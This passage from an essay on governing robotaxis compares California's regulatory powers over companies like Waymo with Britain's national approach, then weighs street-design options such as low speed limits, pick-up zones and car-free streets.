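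The department's new powers to restrict companies are probably more important than the notices. Previously, it could only suspend or revoke a permit, a penalty so drastic that it had acted against just two companies. It can now limit how many cars a company runs, where they go, how fast they drive and in what weather, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). It used these powers in November 2026 to ban Waymo from freeways. Waymo then stopped its freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin as well (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026), so California's decision changed how the cars operated in three other states.

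Cities gained one real power, which lets local officials order robotaxis out of an area during an emergency. The company must direct them to leave within two minutes. It must also answer emergency crews' calls within 30 seconds. During San Francisco's power cut in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times. Dispatchers called the company 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold.

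None of this gives a Californian city control over how automated cars behave in everyday encounters with pedestrians. A notice requires an alleged traffic violation, and moving off close behind a pedestrian may not be one. Companies must now report when a car gets stuck in a traffic lane and a person has to retrieve or drive it, including whether it blocked an emergency vehicle. These reports should provide some of the figures that fire crews have lacked. But companies do not have to report how often their cars startle pedestrians or drive past someone waiting to cross.

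Britain leaves more to the national government. In April 2022, ministers changed the national Highway Code to let a person in a self-driving car watch unrelated content on the car's built-in screen (RAC Foundation, *Automated vehicles prompt change to Highway Code*, 2022). The person may not use a mobile phone and must be ready to take over when prompted. The 2024 Act adds national safety principles that cover the vehicle's own driving. Local taxi-licensing authorities, such as Transport for London, can refuse consent to a robotaxi service, but they do not write its driving rules.

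Britain's system lets the public debate acceptable driving before automated vehicles arrive in large numbers, whereas California has had to write many of its rules after something went wrong. But a national principle has to suit both a village lane and a crowded high street, so it will probably be vague, and companies will still decide the details. A city that knows its streets could help by naming places where it wants vehicles to give way more readily.

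### What streets could look like

Cities already have considerable power over the street itself, and design can settle many encounters before software has to.

A very low speed limit is the gentlest option. A car that needs about 9 metres to stop from 30 km/h can stop from 15 km/h in about 3. Human drivers often ignore such limits, as American cities found a century ago, but an automated vehicle can obey them exactly and slow down everyone behind it. In effect, it has the speed governor that the police chiefs wanted. But driving 500 metres takes two minutes at 15 km/h instead of one at 30 km/h, so the lower limit delays a passenger as much as yielding to all 12 walkers did. Some drivers would also move to neighbouring streets.

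Separate routes let vehicles go faster and remove the need to predict what pedestrians will do. This is reasonable on a freeway, where nobody wants to walk, but on a shopping street it would cause long delays for people on foot. If a fence has openings 200 metres apart, someone halfway between them who wants to reach the shop opposite has to walk an extra 200 metres. This takes nearly two and a half minutes and saves a car about 5 seconds. The Better Cities Project similarly objects to convoys of automated vehicles travelling a metre apart at 100 km/h, because they would form a barrier that nobody on foot could cross. Kerbs also separate people from vehicles, but they still let pedestrians cross and help blind people find the edge of the pavement.

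Pick-up zones would stop robotaxis from blocking bike lanes and restaurant doors. Cities could enforce them with their existing parking powers, and companies could program the cars to use them. But the zones take kerb space from deliveries, parking, trees or café tables. If the nearest one is 200 metres away, someone who walks with difficulty may not be able to make the trip. A city would need to let robotaxis stop closer for disabled passengers, which the apps could easily handle.

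Car-free streets support street life best, because people can stop, talk and let children wander without watching for cars. Pedestrians also don't have to negotiate right of way with robotaxis. However, shops still need deliveries, some residents and disabled visitors need door-to-door transport, and through traffic has to go elsewhere. Cities can also add exemptions over time. San Francisco barred private cars from part of Market Street in 2020, then let Waymo's cars onto it in 2025. Where robotaxis are allowed, the street may still be quieter than it was with private cars, but people on foot have to watch for vehicles again.

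Millard-Ball favours streets like the Dutch *woonerf*, a residential street where pedestrians have priority and may use the whole width. He argues that such designs become more practical when most vehicles are automated. This is plausible for quiet streets, but Ashford's Elwick Square shows the risk of removing kerbs without reducing traffic. As long as human drivers use the street, pedestrians cannot rely on every vehicle to stop.

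Tennant and colleagues describe a distinction between a street's use as a link, for getting through an area, and as a place, where people want to spend time. A main bus route is mostly a link, so frequent signalled crossings suit it. A street of cafés is mostly a place, where a very low speed limit or a ban on through traffic inconveniences travellers less than it benefits everyone else. Many high streets are both, and a city may have to experiment. The city can reverse a speed limit or a trial closure within weeks if it works badly, but a fence or a dedicated lane tends to stay, and people then arrange their trips, shops and homes around it.
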